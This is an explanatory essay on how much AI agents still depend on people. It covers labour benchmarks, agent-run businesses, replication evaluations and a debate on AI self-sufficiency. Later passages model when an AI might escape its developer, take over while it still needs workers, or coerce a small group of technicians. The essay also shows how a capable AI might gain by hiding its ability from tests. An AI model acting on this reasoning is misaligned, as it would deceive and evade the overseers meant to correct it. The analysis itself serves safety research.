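### What agents can do without people now

AI agents have improved very quickly at digital work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, with an average value of $600 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and an agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good.

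When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16 percent by July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026. For comparison, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

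These scores suggest that humans add less and less to this kind of work, and that an agent's potential income is growing. But a score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI is 41.3 percent independent, because the client still has to decide what to order and pay for it, and someone has to check which results are good enough. If an agent delivers ten $600 projects, four of them acceptable, and a person charges $100 to inspect each one, the good projects are worth $2,400 and finding them costs $1,000. The rise in the score also doesn't show how fast the AI's exit payoff is growing. The score rose more than sixteenfold in a year and cannot do so again, because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

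AI research also matters because it could make an AI's exit payoff grow faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated percentage of tasks the agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
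|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. An AI working alone would have to succeed at every necessary step, so its weakest skills would matter most. If a project needed one step of each of these two types and the outcomes were independent, the AI would finish it about 20 percent of the time.

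People also still choose most of the goals. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A success rate on assigned tasks doesn't account for the human contributions of deciding what to study and supplying the chips.

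Running a business comes closer to measuring a single agent's exit payoff, because the agent has to find customers as well as do the work. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account and 77 hours to make a profit without human help.

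All 15 lost money, for a total of $2,742, or about $183 each. Together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. The test is weak evidence about what these agents could earn over a year, since many new human businesses would also lose money in their first three days.

Agents do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine business with an average bank balance of about $15,500. Real customers and suppliers are probably harder to deal with than simulated ones, though the two tests also differ in models, tasks and length.

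The café in Stockholm lasted longer than the 77-hour test. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. In about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, apparently because it forgot what it had already bought.

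An AI manager in San Francisco had a similar problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the manager dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote itself. Better memory might fix such mistakes fairly soon, but an agent would still need staff, since people did all the physical work in the café. An agent that can hire people may be able to do without its employer, though it still depends on humans.

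Robots could eventually do that physical work. In a simulated robot-control test that Anthropic ran itself, the general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A simulation cannot show how long a real robot would last, what it would cost or who would repair it.

The best way to measure what people add to an AI's work is to compare a human–AI team with the same AI working alone. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a recent pilot study that made a slightly different comparison. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model.

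Teams with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what teams with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much a better AI helps a person, but not how much the person contributes to the result. The same speed-up is possible whether the person contributes a lot or very little. Suppose a team scores 100 on a task. The person added 40 if the AI would have scored 60 alone, but only 2 if it would have scored 98.

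Evaluations of autonomous replication test whether an AI could set up and run copies of itself without its developer's help. An AI that succeeded might be able to escape its developer, which would raise its exit payoff from that relationship. But the copies would still run on chips that people make, in data centers that people power and repair. They could spread across existing computers but couldn't replace them.

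### How many people AI still needs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could sustain itself if every human died. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could make copies of itself indefinitely with no humans alive. Such a population would need robots, mines, chip factories and power stations, and would have to maintain them all.

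The definition depends on what AI systems do as well as what they could do. An AI that could run power stations would still depend on people if people ran them. Cotra expects the gap between what AI systems can do and what they do to close within a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own operations.

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and might be within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a less than 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

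Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, which would make results like those of Fable 5.2 important evidence. Lee is more concerned about clumsy hands, short battery life and the cost of repairs. Six years earlier, Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well. These simple machines needed no obvious breakthrough but are still not everywhere, so a humanoid robot that could replace a repair crew might take longer to spread.

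Lee also doubts that an AI would have all the knowledge it needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable. An AI that learned quickly could work out the rest by trial and error.

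Neither forecast gives a date for the last deal. In the earlier example based on Mohseni's model, deals ended when independence reached about 0.96, before the AI could do everything alone. Cotra also thinks AI systems might take over the world while they still needed people for important physical work. Deals could also continue after an AI became self-sufficient if humans could still inflict large losses on it, or if it cared about humans.

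Cotra guesses that the AI supply chain needs tens of millions of people today, and wants someone to map the whole chain and count them. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of the work in many jobs, with a person doing the rest. These people would have to be in many places, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site.

Even if the number stayed high, the workers could lose their leverage. Lee thinks an AI could in theory direct workers who wore cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can replace people. The AI would then need human bodies but not human expertise, so it could easily replace one worker with another.

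The number of people an AI needs could also fall without the AI becoming more independent. If an AI needed only a thousand technicians but would stop working without them, its independence would be close to zero. Cotra warns that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get the help it needs by coercing a small group or finding willing defectors.

The most direct way to measure AI's independence would be to estimate how much of its output would continue if people stopped working at every stage, from mines and chip factories to power stations and data centers. The weakest stage would set the limit. If AI could keep 90 percent of its power supply going but make only 5 percent of the replacement chips it needed, its output would eventually fall to about 5 percent.

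The result would depend on how far ahead the AI looked. Suppose data centers could run without people but would lose 10 percent of their remaining output each month as parts failed. For an AI with a monthly discount factor of 0.99, this shrinking output is worth

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9.2

months of full output. With human support, the AI would get the equivalent of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 months, so its independence is about 0.09. For an AI with a monthly discount factor of 0.5, the two values are about 1.8 and 2, so its independence is 0.91. An impatient AI might therefore be willing to leave long before it could survive for long on its own.

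Dependence is also harder to hide than capability. Mohseni shows that if humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common, a highly capable AI may do better by hiding its ability, even if it cares about humans. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to an AI and tests catch 60 percent of attempts to hide. The AI gains by hiding its ability if the effort of hiding reduces its payoff by less than 40. The AI would find it much harder to hide how many people repair power lines or work in chip factories.

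Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on humans for labor, chips and power, as well as what the systems can do. Repeating these measurements every year would show how fast that dependence is shrinking, which is a better guide to the time left than any single measurement.
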